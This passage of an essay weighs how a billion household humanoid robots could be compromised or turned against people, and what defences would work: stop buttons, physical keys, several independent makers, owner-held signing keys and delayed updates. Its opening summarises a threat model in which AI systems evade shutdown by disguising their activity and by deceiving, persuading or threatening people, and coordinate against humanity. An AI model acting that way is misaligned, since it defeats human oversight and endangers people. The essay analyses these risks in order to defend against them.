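which is the same as 300 million copies working for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, so their number could grow into the billions.

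Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop the systems by switching off the servers, because the systems could disguise what they were doing, or persuade, deceive or threaten people into providing computers out of reach of a shutdown. He also doubts that rival companies' systems would keep each other in check. If the systems were willing to work together against people, he argues, the outcome would depend on their total number and resources compared with humanity's.

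The argument does not depend on household robots. But a robot in every home would give such systems hands and cameras almost everywhere, so they would need fewer human helpers for physical jobs.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on estimates of computing power that could be wrong by a factor of many thousands. The larger assumption is that AI systems almost everywhere would coordinate against people. The Hugging Face incident makes this somewhat more plausible for copies of one model. It provides little evidence that models from rival makers would coordinate, because both models came from OpenAI.

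### Stopping a billion robots by hand

A healthy adult could probably overpower a light humanoid, and a stop button that no software update can alter would work even against a heavy one. But owners who are asleep, or who can't get out of bed without help, might not be able to do either. If owners stopped 90% of a billion hostile robots in the first hour, the remaining 100 million would still outnumber the world's active soldiers several times over.

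A stopped robot also has to stay stopped. If a person can restart it by releasing its stop button and pressing another button, a second robot may be able to do the same. A lock with a physical key would prevent this, as would a battery the owner can remove and hide.

The usual reply is that batteries run down, which is a good argument for robots that have to keep moving. The humanoids listed earlier run for about two to five hours. An owner can cut off the charger at the fuse box, and a grid operator can cut power to a whole district. But a robot that sits and waits uses much less energy. If NEO drew only 10 watts while sitting still, its battery would last three and a half days.

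It might also find another source of power. An electric car with a 60 kilowatt-hour battery holds enough energy to charge NEO about 70 times. The authorities would hesitate to cut power to a district, because that would also stop its lifts, heating and home medical equipment.

### Brooks's doubts about dexterity

Another reply is that the robots would be too clumsy. Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that humanoids trained on videos of people at work will not acquire human skill, because videos leave out touch. He is a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum and now build wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment.

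A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of the most sensitive kind, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes a Swedish experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds, but took about four times as long with her fingertips anaesthetised. A robotics researcher commenting on Brooks's essay was more impressed by how quickly she had learned to manage without touch after relying on it all her life.

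Brooks expects it to be more than ten years before anyone profitably uses humanoids with even minimal dexterity. He thinks plenty of machines will be called humanoids in fifteen years, but many will have wheels, pincers or a different number of arms.

Part of his case has since weakened. Brooks had pointed to 15 household tasks that his colleague Benjie Holson chose, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Holson expected it to be years before robots could do them, but the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Holson had thought that some would require force sensing or hands with many fingers. In remarks quoted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he admits he was wrong, because the robot managed with cameras and pincers.

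Robots can evidently do more with vision than Brooks allowed. But Physical Intelligence had adapted its model to these tasks, so the results don't show that one robot could do them all in an unfamiliar house. Epoch AI adds that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. Brooks may still be right that a general household robot is many years away.

Clumsiness offers people only limited protection. A robot too clumsy to repair a generator may still be able to lean on a door or fall on someone. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking humanoid, because its motors put a lot of energy into its legs as it tries to regain its balance. If it falls, the legs can swing out and hit whoever is nearby. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions also has eight times the mass.

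### Power, repair and chips

Robots that had driven people out of power stations and repair shops would need a good deal of skill to replace them. Suppose each robot worked 20 hours a day and broke down for good after an average of 2,000 hours, because nobody repaired it. If the breakdowns came at random, the share still working after *t* hours would be

e^(−*t* ÷ 2,000).

After 100 days, 37% of the robots would still work. After a year, only 2.6% would, or 26 million out of a billion. The 2,000-hour figure is a guess, and robots might last longer by taking parts from broken ones, but they could not make new chips that way. The most advanced chips come from a small number of plants, which depend on skilled workers and a long chain of specialised suppliers.

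Electricity is a smaller obstacle. A billion robots using 210 watts each, NEO's average, would need 210 gigawatts, about 6% of the world's average electricity output. A solar roof that averaged 500 watts could keep two of them working. The grid needs fuel and constant repairs, but the robots could run on a small part of it.

Robots could not keep themselves running without people today. Commercial success could change this, because companies will want robots to mend power lines, repair other robots and work in chip plants. Even slow robots could do these jobs, since one that takes five times as long as a person but works 20 hours a day does four hours of human work. If people then left these jobs and lost the skills, they would depend on the robots. A country could check for this dependence by regularly running part of its grid and water supply with the robots switched off.

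Even now, robots' need for repairs does not protect people from a short attack, because robots that locked people in their homes for two days would not need spare parts.

### One maker or ten

Suppose there are a billion robots and each maker has a 1% chance every year of being compromised, either because an intruder takes over its fleet or because the maker turns the robots against their owners. The table compares one maker with ten makers of equal size whose failures are independent.

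| | One maker | Ten makers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one compromise in a year | 1% | 9.6% |
| Robots affected if one maker is compromised | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Robots not affected | none | 900 million |
| Hostile robots left after owners stop 90% of them | 100 million | 10 million |
| Average number of robots affected per year | 10 million | 10 million |

With ten makers instead of one, a compromise is almost ten times as likely but affects a tenth as many robots, so the average number of hostile robots is the same. Splitting the fleet is still worthwhile if harm grows faster than the number of hostile robots. It probably does, because with a single maker the robots of the police and the ambulance service would fail at the same time as everyone else's. If ten times as many hostile robots did a hundred times as much harm, having ten makers would cut the average harm to about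 a tenth.

Smaller makers may have weaker security. If each of the ten had a 3% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise would rise to 26%. Under the same assumption about how harm grows, the average harm would still be less than a third of the average with one maker.

It would be safer for the 900 million unaffected robots to call for help, open doors and carry people outside than to fight the others. For them to fight, their makers would first have to teach every household robot to attack, and an intruder in any of those fleets could use that ability.

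All of this assumes that the makers fail independently. The chance that all ten are compromised in the same year is then 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. But if they all use a planning model from one supplier, and there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone compromises it in a way that affects every robot, the yearly chance of losing all billion robots is at least one in a thousand. This common-cause failure outweighs the protection gained from having ten separate makers. A government that could give orders to all ten would create the same problem.

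It is also unrealistic to assume that all makers have equal shares of the robots. An intruder would probably target the largest maker, which would account for more than a third of the robots if the market stayed as concentrated as it is today.

### When ownership would protect people

Universal ownership could make people harder to coerce if each person actually controlled their own robot. That would require several makers, each training its own models and using its own servers and signing keys. Every robot would also need a local stop that anyone nearby could use, since the robot attacking someone may belong to a neighbour.

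The owner would also need their own key, for example on a card kept at home. The robot would accept commands and updates only with a signature from that card, so someone who broke into the maker's servers could not command it. The robot would have to check the signature in hardware that no update can change.

Owner-held keys are much less effective if people approve every update immediately. Suppose a maker sends out a malicious update and someone discovers it three days later. If owners approve it at an even pace over 30 days, 10% of the robots will have installed it by then. If 95% of owners approve it on the first day, the keys will protect only 5% of the robots. By default, robots could wait a random number of days before installing updates, except for urgent repairs that an outside body had also signed. This would not help against a hidden function that stayed dormant longer than the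 delay.

A master key for emergencies would remove most of this protection, because whoever held or stole it could command every robot. Renting would also remove most of it if the rental companies kept the keys, because a few companies would then own and command the robots that everyone lives with.

Dependence can also make an owner's rights useless. Someone who can't get out of bed without the robot is not free to switch it off, even with a key and a working stop button. That person also needs another way to get up, such as a neighbour who can come, a simple hoist, or a second robot from another maker.
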